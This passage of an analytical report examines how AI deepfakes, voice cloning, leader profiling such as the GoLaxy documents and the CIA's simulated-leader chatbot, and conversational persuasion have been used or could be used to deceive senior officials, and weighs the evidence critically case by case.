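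Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, spoke to the impostor that Friday. He asked to talk in Russian through a German interpreter, although the real Klitschko lived in Hamburg for years and speaks fluent German. He complained that Ukrainian refugees were cheating the German benefits system, and wanted help sending men back to fight and organising a gay pride parade in Kyiv. According to DW's *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (2022), Giffey talked to him for 15 minutes before anyone became suspicious. Madrid's mayor ended his call after a few minutes, and Budapest's ended his after some "suspiciously provocative questions".

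The impostor probably wanted to embarrass the mayors and stir up resentment of refugees. The mayors broadly denied discussing anything confidential, and none appears to have acted on his requests. Berlin issued its public warning about two days after the Vienna call.

That warning said the caller was apparently a deepfake, and Giffey called the technology "a tool of modern warfare". By Sunday the journalist Daniel Laufer had found that five published images of the calls exactly matched frames of a real interview Klitschko had given in April, in both facial expression and background. The interview was on YouTube. Software that generates a face to fit new words should produce different images. Laufer suggested that someone had instead cut the interview into snippets and played them during the call, so that any jumps looked like a poor connection. Florian Gallwitz, a professor of computer science,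 agreed, and suspected that talk of deepfakes served to hide how clumsy the tricks were. Human Rights Watch (2022) also described the manipulation as largely low-tech and noted that two Russian comedians had claimed responsibility.

Officials who have been fooled have a reason to blame advanced technology, since it is more embarrassing to have been deceived by a comedian using edited video. But misidentifying the method can lead to the wrong defence. Software that detects AI-generated faces would not have flagged real footage of Klitschko, whereas a call to his office would have exposed the impostor.

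The use of AI is also uncertain in a hoax on Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas. In September 2023 she joined a video conference, with other officials present, with someone posing as Moussa Faki, chair of the African Union Commission, according to Africa Briefing's *Estonia’s PM falls victim to deepfake scam involving African Union Chairperson*. The impostors first made contact by email from a false address. That should have prompted a check, because Faki's office normally arranges such meetings through a formal diplomatic note (Global Voices, 2023). The claim that the impostors used AI comes from Faki's spokesperson, who wrote of deepfake video calls to European capitals. She may be right, but the mayors hoaxed in 2022 were just as confident that AI had been used on them.

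### The call to Senator Cardin

The evidence that AI was used is stronger in the case of Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee in 2024. On 19 September his office received an email from someone claiming to be Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'Deepfake' caller posing as Ukraine's ex-foreign minister talks to US Senator*. On the Zoom call that followed, the caller looked and sounded like Kuleba.

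The caller asked Cardin, "Do you support long-range missiles into Russian territory?" and said he needed an answer. He also asked politically charged questions about the coming election. Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation*, which broke the story, quotes these details from a notice the Senate's security office sent to senior aides. The office thought the caller was probably trying to get the senator to comment on a candidate.

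Ukraine was then pressing Washington for permission to fire American missiles deep into Russia, so a recording of a powerful senator endorsing such strikes would have been useful propaganda. People briefed on the investigation told Punchbowl that, based on the caller's questions, the Russian government could be behind the call. The real Kuleba said he was "99 percent sure" that Russian pranksters had made it. Neither he nor the investigators published evidence of Russian involvement.

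Cardin became suspicious because the questions were out of character for Kuleba, two Senate aides said in a report carried by Stars and Stripes (2024). He ended the call, and his office alerted the authorities. In his statement he said the deception had become clear immediately, but the impostor had already asked several questions. The security office credited the impostor with "technical sophistication and believability". It sent its notice on Monday 23 September, four days after the email. There is no sign that the call changed Cardin's position or any decision about missiles.

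Nobody has published a technical examination of the call, and the people who described it said only that AI was likely. Recycled footage is unlikely to explain the call, because the caller discussed matters then in the news, in what seemed to be Kuleba's own voice, and an old interview could not have included them. A skilled mimic could have imitated the voice but would still have needed a way to reproduce Kuleba's face.

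This impostor, like the false Macron who spoke to Duda, gave himself away by what he said, so better software would not have helped him. He might have kept up the deception much longer if he had only listened, or had asked questions the real Kuleba would have asked.

Impostors had used this approach before. In 2018 someone posing as a Latvian diplomat contacted the staff of another senator, Jeanne Shaheen, asked about sanctions on Russia and tried to arrange a call with Latvia's foreign minister. Earlier in 2024 Britain's foreign secretary, David Cameron, had taken a video call from someone posing as Petro Poroshenko, the former president of Ukraine. After the approach to Cardin, his committee told its staff to look closely at the phone numbers and email addresses of people claiming to be powerful.

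### The cloned voice of Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025 an unknown person opened an account in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The person contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable of 3 July described in Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). At least two of the five received voicemails in an AI-generated voice, and one received a text inviting them to talk on Signal, according to The Star's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*.

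The State Department thought the sender probably wanted to manipulate the recipients. It saw no direct cyber threat to itself, but warned that information shared with outsiders could leak if the impostor compromised the people contacted. This sounds more like an attempt to get information or access than to change a government's policy.

Little is known about how the recipients reacted, and the cable did not identify them. In *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, Lee (2025) reports that one US official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The official spoke anonymously for a department with an interest in playing the matter down, but the crude methods described make the claim plausible. The department warned embassies roughly two and a half weeks after the first messages. How it discovered the impostor is not public.

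The timing could have helped the impostor. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, so a foreign minister could reasonably have expected an urgent message from Rubio that month. There is no evidence that the sender chose the moment deliberately or mentioned Iran.

Cloned voices also work better in voicemails than in live calls, because the forger can re-record the message until it sounds right and the listener cannot interrupt with a question. The Rubio impostor only had to sound like him for a few seconds and ask for a reply, without having to improvise as the Kuleba impostor did.

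Cheap voice cloning makes a familiar voice much weaker evidence of who is speaking. To take invented figures, suppose that 10% of unexpected messages from a foreign minister's new account are fake, and that only one impostor in twenty can imitate him convincingly. Hearing the right voice then lowers the chance of a fake to about 0.6%. If every impostor can imitate him, the chance stays at 10%. A listener who learned to trust voices before cloning was common will be far too confident that the message is real.

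### The wider campaign

Someone impersonated Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, as well as Rubio. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that elected officials and business executives had received messages and calls from a person posing as Wiles. Some heard a voice that sounded like hers. Lee recounts that the calls did not come from her number, but that the impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts in her personal phone. With those contacts, an impostor would know who would expect to hear from her.

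The FBI had warned that month of a campaign under way since April. Its December notice, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traces the activity back to at least 2023 and adds White House staff, cabinet members and members of Congress to the list of people impersonated. The impostors usually text first, briefly discuss a subject the target knows well, and almost at once ask to move to an encrypted app. Some then ask for money, a copy of a passport or an introduction to someone else. Others ask for a code that lets them copy the target's contacts.

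Much of this is ordinary fraud, but impostors have also asked about trade and security negotiations and offered to arrange meetings with the president. Those approaches would interest an intelligence service, although the FBI does not say who is responsible. Even an undramatic lie could affect diplomacy, because a foreign official who believes he is talking to the White House may reveal how far his government will compromise, or adjust its position to suit a fake American offer.

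The FBI also warns that a compromised account can help the impostor reach the next person. This is more serious than a cloned voice on an unfamiliar number. If an impostor controls a minister's real account, a colleague who replies to it to check will get a reassuring answer from the impostor, so the check has to go through another channel.

### Cases from 2026

The cases reported in 2026 mainly concern money and access to accounts. In October, Mexican authorities announced the arrest of a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his wife, his children and a bodyguard. They are accused of using AI-cloned voices to extort judges, governors and employees of the presidency, according to Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026). The security ministry said the sums were substantial. No court has yet tested the charges, and the case had nothing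 to do with foreign policy. But if the account is right, a family and its bodyguard reached employees of the presidency without help from a foreign state.

The false prime minister of Singapore belongs to the same type, since Beltran describes him as existing only to steal money.

Some impersonators have moved to methods that need no AI. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), issued in September, warns that people have been messaging prominent targets, their relatives and their acquaintances since late 2025, sometimes posing as government officials. Their links misuse OAuth, a standard system for letting one application use a person's account on another. The victim approves the request without giving away a password. An attacker who wants to read a minister's mail can do this without speaking to anyone, and may find it more useful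 than a perfect imitation of the president.

### A false surrender and a false order

The fake Zelenskyy surrender video of March 2022 was aimed at Ukrainian soldiers and civilians rather than at a leader. Zelenskyy's office disowned it at once. Meyer says its quality was too poor to fool anyone, and no Ukrainian unit is known to have laid down its arms because of it.

The forgery had weaknesses besides its quality. Zelenskyy was addressing the country by video almost every day, so soldiers could compare the fake with many genuine recordings and expect a new one within hours. Their commanders had also not told them to surrender. A better forgery would be more dangerous if the real president were missing or cut off from communications, because he could not appear in public to deny it.

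In April 2024 a forger used a synthetic copy of Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s voice to tell soldiers to "retaliate against China if necessary". The forger also used the voice to condemn as treason an informal understanding with China attributed to Marcos's predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte. The audio appeared with still pictures of Chinese vessels in the South China Sea in a video on a YouTube channel called Dapat Balita. *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (Zagrusvon, 2025), a master's dissertation, reconstructs the case from news reports and online traces.

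The clip appeared while the Philippines and China were in dispute over reefs and shoals that both claim, and shortly before Philippine and American forces were due to begin their large annual exercise. The presidential communications office denied the recording on the evening of 23 April, and the main news organisations reported this within hours. Zagrusvon estimates that the clip had been public for three to four days by then. She found no sign that the platform had labelled it as manipulated.

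Three days would be far too slow for a leader who had to respond to the clip that afternoon. But the video and its channel have disappeared, so Zagrusvon had to estimate the upload date from outside statistics on the channel. The three days are also counted from publication rather than from when officials noticed the clip. A government that ignores an obscure video until people start sharing it may be acting sensibly, because an early denial can give a forgery its first large audience.

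It is unclear whom the forger wanted to deceive. Philippine officers get their orders through the chain of command, not from YouTube. Chinese officials could not easily monitor that chain, so they might have treated the recording as evidence of what Marcos intended. But a president planning to attack would be unlikely to announce it on a little-known channel, and Chinese observers could see whether Philippine ships were moving. The talk of treason suggests that the forger may have cared more about the quarrel between Marcos's and Duterte's supporters.

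No one has traced a military decision to the clip. Zagrusvon's appendix includes a picture of a confrontation at Scarborough Shoal that happened after the clip circulated, but Chinese and Philippine vessels had been confronting each other there for years, so the timing doesn't show that the clip caused the confrontation.

### The India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan, two weeks after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. Many forgeries circulated during the four days of fighting. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* lists AI-made satellite images, false videos of damaged airfields and a fake of Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat. Indian television channels also broadcast old or AI-generated footage as if it showed the fighting.

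The most alarming item on the list is an audio clip in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. It reportedly spread after India hit the Nur Khan air base on 10 May. An Indian leader who believed the clip could have thought a nuclear attack more likely, at a dangerous moment. But the article is an opinion piece with few sources. It does not name any official who heard or believed the clip, or say how long the clip circulated before someone exposed it. The forgeries seem to have been aimed mainly at the public on each side, to raise or damage morale.

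Both governments also had better information than social media. They had radar and reports from their own forces, and the two armies' heads of operations spoke by phone, which is how they agreed the ceasefire on 10 May. No known decision by either government was based on a forgery. A forged clip could still have influenced leaders indirectly by making the public demand revenge, but that effect would be very hard to separate from the effect of the real missiles.

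One forgery did reach a senior minister. Some days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, reportedly told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called the Pakistani air force the undisputed king of the skies. The words came from a fake image of the newspaper's front page, which journalists at Dawn exposed. People usually describe the image as AI-generated, though a forger could have made it with ordinary editing software.

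The mistake embarrassed Dar but is not known to have changed any policy. The fighting was over, and he was praising the air force rather than deciding how to use it. Still, the page got past whoever prepared or checked his remarks, probably because it was flattering. Officials who would have questioned a report of a Pakistani defeat had little wish to question a British newspaper's praise. A call to London or a look at the paper's website would have exposed the forgery.

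The same weakness could matter more before a war than after one. A minister who believes forged praise of his air force may overestimate what it can do in the next crisis. One forged newspaper page would not be enough to convince him, but a forger can keep producing them.

### A coup in Paris

On 9 December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted a video made with AI in which television journalists reported that a colonel had seized power in France. The video showed police lights flashing in front of the Eiffel Tower. It drew more than 12 million views, according to News Central's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video*.

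An African leader, whom Macron did not name, then sent him a message: "My dear president. What's happening in your country? I'm very worried." LBC reports that Macron's staff asked Facebook to take the video down, and that the company refused because the video broke no rules. Macron also tried and failed to persuade the company himself. The teenager said he only wanted to show off his technical skills.

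The forger had no political aim, yet he apparently alarmed a national leader, which the makers of the Zelenskyy and Marcos forgeries are not known to have done. Macron is the only source for the story, which he told while complaining about Facebook. The leader reacted sensibly: he asked the person most likely to know and, as far as anyone has reported, did nothing else.

Checking a report with its supposed victim is less reliable for a coup than for most false reports. If the coup had been real, the colonel might have had Macron's phone, so a calm reply would have proved little. A neighbouring government deciding whether to move troops would have needed an answer from its own embassy or from someone else in Paris.

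### Genuine recordings taken for fakes

A government can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a genuine recording. The best-documented examples are from Sudan. Its army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by General Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, found that AI forgeries were still rare there compared with other kinds of false content, although suspicion of them was common.

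Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumor that Hemedti was dead. When videos of him appeared, they said the videos were AI-generated or showed a twin or even a robot. Well-known politicians repeated the claim, although deepfake detection had contradicted it. The Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing of his death. Only 52.6% believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

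These were members of the public, and it is not known whether the army's leaders believed their supporters' story. But if al-Burhan had thought his opponent was dead, he might have ignored a genuine threat or offer to negotiate, and no recording could have changed his mind.

In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that his rivals had used AI to make a leaked recording of him and others making remarks that angered many Sudanese. Investigations found that the recording was authentic. Mohamed examined 105 of the most popular replies to Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% distrusted it. Many replies argued that AI could not produce three people talking over one another and making inside jokes in local slang. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker as the software improves.

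For comparison, Mohamed studied the response to a forged recording that circulated in March 2024, in which al-Burhan seemed to discuss an attack on civilians with a senior officer. An Israeli news presenter shared it as genuine, and Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. Of 106 popular replies, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post, largely because the people replying disliked the presenter. Only about a tenth of the objections mentioned AI, while more attacked the presenter. Some people accepted the recording and defended what the general appeared to say in it.

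The samples are small and consist of the most-liked comments on one platform, and Mohamed had to infer what people believed from short remarks. But the pattern matters for advisers too, because a staff that rejects forgeries only when they are politically unwelcome will accept the ones that suit it, as the Pakistani case suggests. According to Mohamed, a member of the public used AI to make a recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians, and Sudan's state television broadcast it even though it had already been declared a fake.

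The case closest to a link with military action involved a genuine video that some people suspected was fake. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, write that an accusation of a deepfake helped to bring about a coup in Gabon. Soldiers tried to seize power there in January 2019 but failed within hours. A week earlier, President Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke, had given a stiff New Year address that some opponents called a fake. The soldiers complained in a statement that the address had strengthened doubts about whether Bongo was fit to govern, but a genuine video of a sick man could do that without any rumour of AI. The soldiers were also rebels rather than a government deciding about war.

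### What may have stayed hidden

Walker and colleagues built a database of political deepfakes partly because so little causal evidence connected deepfakes to events. One of their clearer examples is a false picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which caused a dip in the US stock market in 2023. Traders can lose money by waiting even a minute to check, so they have a reason to act on a doubtful picture. Most governments in the cases above had more time and little to lose by phoning to check.

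The public record is also likely to leave out the most successful operations. It contains calls that a target saw through, hoaxes that the hoaxers publicised, and campaigns that a government chose to reveal. An intelligence service that used a cloned voice to get useful answers from a minister would keep quiet about it, and the minister might never find out.

Large military decisions are harder to hide. Pakistan's air force went on alert after the hoax call to Zardari in 2008, and newspapers reported the story about a week later. If an AI forgery had put a country's forces on alert since 2022, there is a fair chance someone would have reported it by now. A forgery that made a minister concede a point in a negotiation, or distrust an ally for a month, could easily have gone unnoticed.

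## Profiles and simulations of individual officials

Senator Cardin ended his call with the person posing as Dmytro Kuleba after the caller asked questions that were out of character for Kuleba. A caller who knew more about both men might have kept the senator talking. The better a sender knows someone, the better they can tailor a message to that person. Intelligence services have long written profiles of foreign leaders by hand. AI can help compile many more profiles and can also simulate the people they describe.

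### The Camp David profiles

In August 1978, shortly before he hosted Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, at Camp David, President Jimmy Carter visited the CIA and asked to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin and Sadat". On 24 August the agency's director sent him short profiles of both men, prepared without AI, with a covering memo, *Personality Profiles of Sadat and Begin* (Turner, 1978), that promised more the following week.

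*Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (Post, 1979) describes how the CIA's psychological unit saw Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin. Sadat cared about his place in history and hated detail. Begin was precise and legalistic, and in his memoirs he recalled arguing with his Russian jailers about the Soviet legal code. The unit concluded that Sadat would make tactical concessions if he believed he would reach his larger goals. Henry Kissinger had already used this approach as secretary of state, getting past deadlocks over technical points by appealing to Sadat's long-range aims. At one lunch Kissinger praised Sadat's broad vision and Sadat praised Kissinger's negotiating skill, so it is unclear who was influencing whom.

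After 13 days with the two leaders, Carter said he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles. He was well placed to judge their accuracy, though he was also thanking the agency after the summit's success. His praise does not show that the profiles helped to produce the agreement. Post, whose unit wrote them, acknowledged that the validity of such studies was as disputed in 1979 as when Walter Langer analysed Hitler for American wartime intelligence. A former colleague, writing for Brookings, recalls that Post had to struggle to be included in discussions.

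Carter's use of the profiles was not manipulation in itself, because he was mediating between two men who knew what he wanted, but a manipulator would want the same kind of information about a leader.

Profiles took a long time to write. In April 1977, after reading the study of Sadat on a Friday, Carter asked for one of Shimon Peres, the expected next prime minister of Israel, by Monday. The analysts were still on their first draft when Begin won the election, and they had to start again on him, though few American officials knew him. A language model could have read Begin's two memoirs and drafted a summary within minutes. Post found the impressions of people who had dealt with a leader in person especially valuable, but officials had often never written these down, so a model could not have drawn on them.

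### What GoLaxy collected

In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of Chinese-language documents. He pasted parts of them into a language model to find out what they were, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. They came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein's colleague Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, was very sceptical at first. The source was probably an employee upset about wages and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

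The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released the GoLaxy documents in September. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson describe them as the record of a company that harvests data, builds precise profiles and spreads AI-driven propaganda on a large scale.

GoLaxy claimed in one document to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. The New York Times names Byron Donalds, Chip Roy and Andy Biggs among them, and reports that all the representatives listed were Republicans. The company also tracked more than 2,000 American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of Donald Trump.

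Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, has since published an analysis with different numbers. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the analysis describes an American elections dashboard with data on more than 4,000 political figures, 5,000 journalists and all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. That Congress had 535 voting members. The figure of 117 may come from mistaking the Congress's number for a count of people, or the documents may contain two different lists. Until this is clear, the figure deserves little weight.

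The profiles' contents matter more than their number. According to The New York Times, the documents do not show how detailed the data on American politicians was or what GoLaxy did with it. A profile could contain little more than a name, a photograph and a party affiliation.

More is known about GoLaxy's files on Taiwan. According to Taipei Times (2026), GoLaxy had files on 170 politicians there, including President William Lai and his foreign minister. The files recorded party, career, birthplace, residence, education and religion, and included a short biography. Much of this would appear in an ordinary reference book. Unlike the profiles by Post's analysts, the files as described include no attempt to explain how a leader thought and negotiated.

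Two other parts of the Taiwan material would be more useful to a manipulator. One project involved sorting people mentioned in the news into hardline, friendly, swing and objective figures. A separate database linked party leaders to their offices and let users search for the politicians who controlled key points in Taiwan's political system.

Large databases can also omit obvious targets. Taipei Times (2020) reported that profiles leaked in 2020 from another Chinese company, Zhenhua Data, included a Taiwanese singer and a television news anchor but not Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president.

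### What the documents do not prove

Goldstein and Benson described the most ambitious version of the system in an essay for The New York Times, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). In their account, GoLaxy continually builds psychological profiles from social media and fits its content to a person's values, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities. Fake online personas can then hold what looks like a conversation and adapt as it goes on. Goldstein and Benson call this technology operational but acknowledge that the documents contain no specific examples of such conversations.

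That omission matters because some of the documents were sales material, which The Online Citizen describes as a pitch apparently prepared for senior figures at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Those figures had reason to want a system that could infer people's thoughts, and would not have welcomed an account of its failures. The pitch is therefore good evidence of what the company wanted to build, but much weaker evidence of what it had built.

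GoLaxy denied that it had developed a bot network or psychological profiling tools, and said it had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections. It made a narrower claim about American officials, telling The New York Times that its products relied mainly on open-source data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". That statement could be true even if GoLaxy held data on officials that it had gathered along with everyone else's.

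GoLaxy also said it was independent of any government agency. But after the newspaper contacted it, the company began deleting references to its national security work for the Chinese government from its website. Former US officials said American spy agencies had information confirming that GoLaxy worked with Chinese intelligence. The company's denial is therefore hard to believe, but its government ties are not evidence that its profiling worked.

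The same officials had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy operation in the United States. The campaigns described in the documents were aimed at the public. In Hong Kong the company reportedly sifted through 180,000 Twitter accounts to counter opposition to the 2020 national security law, and before Taiwan's election in January 2024 it recommended messages to exploit political divisions. It is unclear whether its system generated and sent propaganda automatically in these campaigns. None of the published accounts describes GoLaxy approaching a minister or adviser, or preparing a message for one in a crisis.

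Most of the GoLaxy documents that carry dates are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before the company adopted DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in 2025. The documents may understate what GoLaxy can do now, even if they exaggerate what it could do when they were written.

Later research has made GoLaxy look less exceptional. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes it as part of a large Chinese industry that developed to monitor domestic opinion for local governments, universities and hospitals. Ohlberg reports that GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating fake personas on Facebook, and that most systems in the industry still depend on human operators. Doublethink Lab identified four accounts that it was confident GoLaxy ran, partly because the company's engineers had followed or befriended two of them.

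In their reports on Doublethink Lab's analysis, Taipei Times says that GoLaxy created at least 100 virtual characters to talk to target audiences, while The Online Citizen says that it planned to.

Ohlberg warns against both exaggerating and underestimating such firms. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) observes that the effect of their campaigns on public opinion remains in question, even where AI has increased the quantity and quality of the content. But GoLaxy's listed clients include a Chinese military unit that oversees psychological operations against Taiwan, and that unit would have an obvious use for files on the island's leaders.

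### The CIA's simulated leaders

By January 2025, the CIA had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. The chatbot helps analysts predict how leaders will behave, which they already did using public information and spies' reports.

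The chatbot's stated purpose is to understand leaders, and there is no evidence that the agency has used it to deceive one. But a simulation that predicts how a president would react to an honest proposal could also be used to predict his reaction to a forged one. In 1963, Lefebvre proposed simulating an adversary's decisions, and a language model lets people do this in ordinary conversation.

The chatbot's predictive accuracy is not public. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised its development, describing it as an app the agency had deployed in a "cheaper, faster fashion". The officials quoted in the report named no simulated leaders and gave no measure of accuracy.

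The year before, Mulchandani had told Fortune (2024) that analysts had to be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". He was speaking about the agency's use of generative AI in general. A summary can meet that standard by citing the report behind each sentence. A simulated president's answer is harder to trace, because the model may have drawn it from an intercepted conversation, a newspaper profile or general patterns in how presidents talk.

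Testing a simulation of a leader fairly is difficult. If a model is asked what John F. Kennedy would do about Soviet missiles in Cuba, a correct answer doesn't show that it can predict his decisions, because its training data includes what he did. A fair test has to record the prediction before the leader decides. It also has to compare the simulation with a simple rule. If a leader shows restraint in nine crises out of ten, a rule that always predicts restraint will be right 90% of the time but will miss the one case in which he attacks.

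Leaders also face few real crises, so it is hard to rule out that a simulation predicted their decisions by luck. Coin tosses would predict four yes-or-no decisions correctly one time in sixteen. An agency that simulated dozens of leaders could therefore expect a few perfect scores by chance, and might then trust those simulations most.

### From a profile to a decision

Even a good profile of a leader may partly describe the leader's staff. Speechwriters, diplomats and lawyers draft much of what a leader says in public, so a model trained on speeches partly learns how they write. Unscripted remarks reveal more about the leader, but leaders adapt those to their audience too.

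CIA analysts faced a version of this problem when they tried to infer Sadat's character from his words. In the months after he visited Jerusalem in November 1977, he said "I" much more often. They took this as a sign that he was increasingly preoccupied with his own role, which they called his "Nobel Prize complex". But the visit had also made him a television celebrity, and he may have said "I" more often because he was answering questions about his own trip. The analysts had other evidence, including accounts that he was refusing to accept bad news. A company with only public text could not check its interpretation against such evidence, and its AI could misinterpret the pronouns even if it counted them correctly.

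Past behaviour can also mislead. When Begin took office, the CIA's study left open whether a man who had spent his career in opposition could compromise as a national leader. At a dinner the agency held in the spring of 1978 to discuss personality in the Middle East conflict, a senior official suggested that Begin and Sadat were so different that they should never be in the same room. That September they reached an agreement after almost two weeks at Camp David. Post explains that the special circumstances of the summit temporarily narrowed their differences. He may well be right, but that would mean the circumstances mattered more than the traits, as they might in a military crisis.

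Post thought most leaders' decisions had several causes and that personality mattered most in unstructured negotiations between leaders from different cultures. A leader's character can affect a late-night phone call, like the ones Zardari and Duda took, more than an order to put forces on alert, which usually passes through plans, advisers and allies.

A simulation also cannot reveal whether the real leader believed a message. The British planners of 1944 learned that from decrypted German signals. A manipulator who tries a forged report on a simulated minister learns only what follows from his own assumptions about her, and if those are wrong, repeating the test will give the same wrong answer. The real minister has read that morning's intelligence and spoken to people who are not in the simulation. She may also have changed since anyone last studied her. The CIA had to update its study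 of Sadat within a year and a half, even though he still held the same job.

### What a rough profile can do

These objections are strong against the claim that a profile lets anyone control a leader, but much weaker against the claim that it improves a manipulator's odds. Kissinger knew without a simulation of Sadat that he should talk about history and avoid the details. The planners of Fortitude knew where Hitler expected the invasion, and their plan relied on the weak point in how information was filtered before it reached him.

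A profile can be unreliable about individuals and still be useful. Suppose 17 of 170 politicians are open to persuasion on some question, and an AI system classifies each politician correctly 85% of the time. It will pick out about 14 of the 17, but also wrongly pick about 23 of the other 153. Of the 37 people on its list, 14 are persuadable, or 38%, compared with 10% of the whole group.

An operation that relies on one name from that list will probably fail. The list is still much better than guessing, since 37 politicians picked at random would include only about four persuadable ones. It is useful to a manipulator who can easily approach many people, but far less useful to one who must influence a particular president on a particular night, because he cannot move on to the next name.

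A rough profile could help a manipulator choose the moment, the messenger and the theme. Choosing the moment often takes little psychology, since anyone following the news in November 2008 knew that Pakistan's government was frightened. For choosing the messenger, a list of the people an official knows may be more useful than an analysis of his childhood. The person who impersonated Susie Wiles seemed to have such a list from her phone. The fake newspaper page that reached Pakistan's foreign minister in 2025 praised his country's air force, a theme its maker could guess a minister might like without a psychological profile.

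If a forger can choose a good theme with so little knowledge, an elaborate profile adds less than the companies selling profiles suggest. It may be most useful for showing which adviser to approach. A leader who hates detail, as Sadat did, has to rely on someone else to read it, and that person might be easier to reach. But advisers usually give fewer speeches and interviews for a model to study, so AI may profile them less accurately than it profiles leaders.

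Tailoring a message to a profile can also backfire on the manipulator. If the profile wrongly describes a stubborn leader as timid, a threat may make him more defiant. A minister may become suspicious of a stranger who knows too much about her private worries. A general message avoids these risks, so tailoring is worthwhile only if it is persuasive enough to outweigh them. Experimenters can at least measure how much more persuasive it is.

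## Experiments on AI persuasion

Personal information about the target makes an AI system only slightly more persuasive, according to the largest experiment on the question. In the same experiment, AI shifted people's opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale in a nine-minute chat, without any prior information about them.

In most experiments on AI persuasion, paid volunteers rate how far they agree with a statement, exchange text messages with a language model instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. Researchers compare them with people who chatted about something else. This method measures fairly well how a conversation affects the average volunteer, but it is much harder to tell whether the result applies to a head of government.

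### What tailoring adds

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025) had 900 Americans take part in ten-minute online debates against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some of the opponents, both human and AI, received information about the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

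People who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without them. In other words, when the informed AI and the uninformed human were not equally persuasive, the AI was more persuasive 64% of the time. GPT-4 without the facts was not reliably more persuasive than a human, and having the facts did not measurably help human debaters.

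The paper originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with the facts than without them, but that result came from a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) estimate that the facts raised the odds of agreement by 49%, with a margin of error from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The experiment is good evidence that an AI with some personal facts can out-argue an anonymous stranger, but weak evidence that the facts were the reason.

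A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found almost no benefit from tailoring. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, using personal information in three ways. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. The other two trained models on such data along with details like age and party. On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

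Smaller studies have found mixed results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. By contrast, participants in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their politics, and were willing to donate slightly more to a politician who used matched messages. However, people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

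These results may all be right, because the studies made different comparisons. The 81% figure compares an informed AI with an uninformed human, so it includes the benefits of both the facts and the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues compared tailored AI with untailored AI. Their untailored models could also adapt to what the participant typed, leaving less for a profile to add. The debate study had only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, too few to distinguish a slight benefit from a large one.

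All these tests also used shallow information about the volunteers, such as age and party. Those details are much less useful than what the planners of Fortitude knew about Hitler, which was where he expected the invasion. The experiments show how much basic tailoring helps someone writing to thousands of people. They would not detect the effect of one accurate secret about a particular minister, which could be far larger.

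### Dense facts and their cost in accuracy

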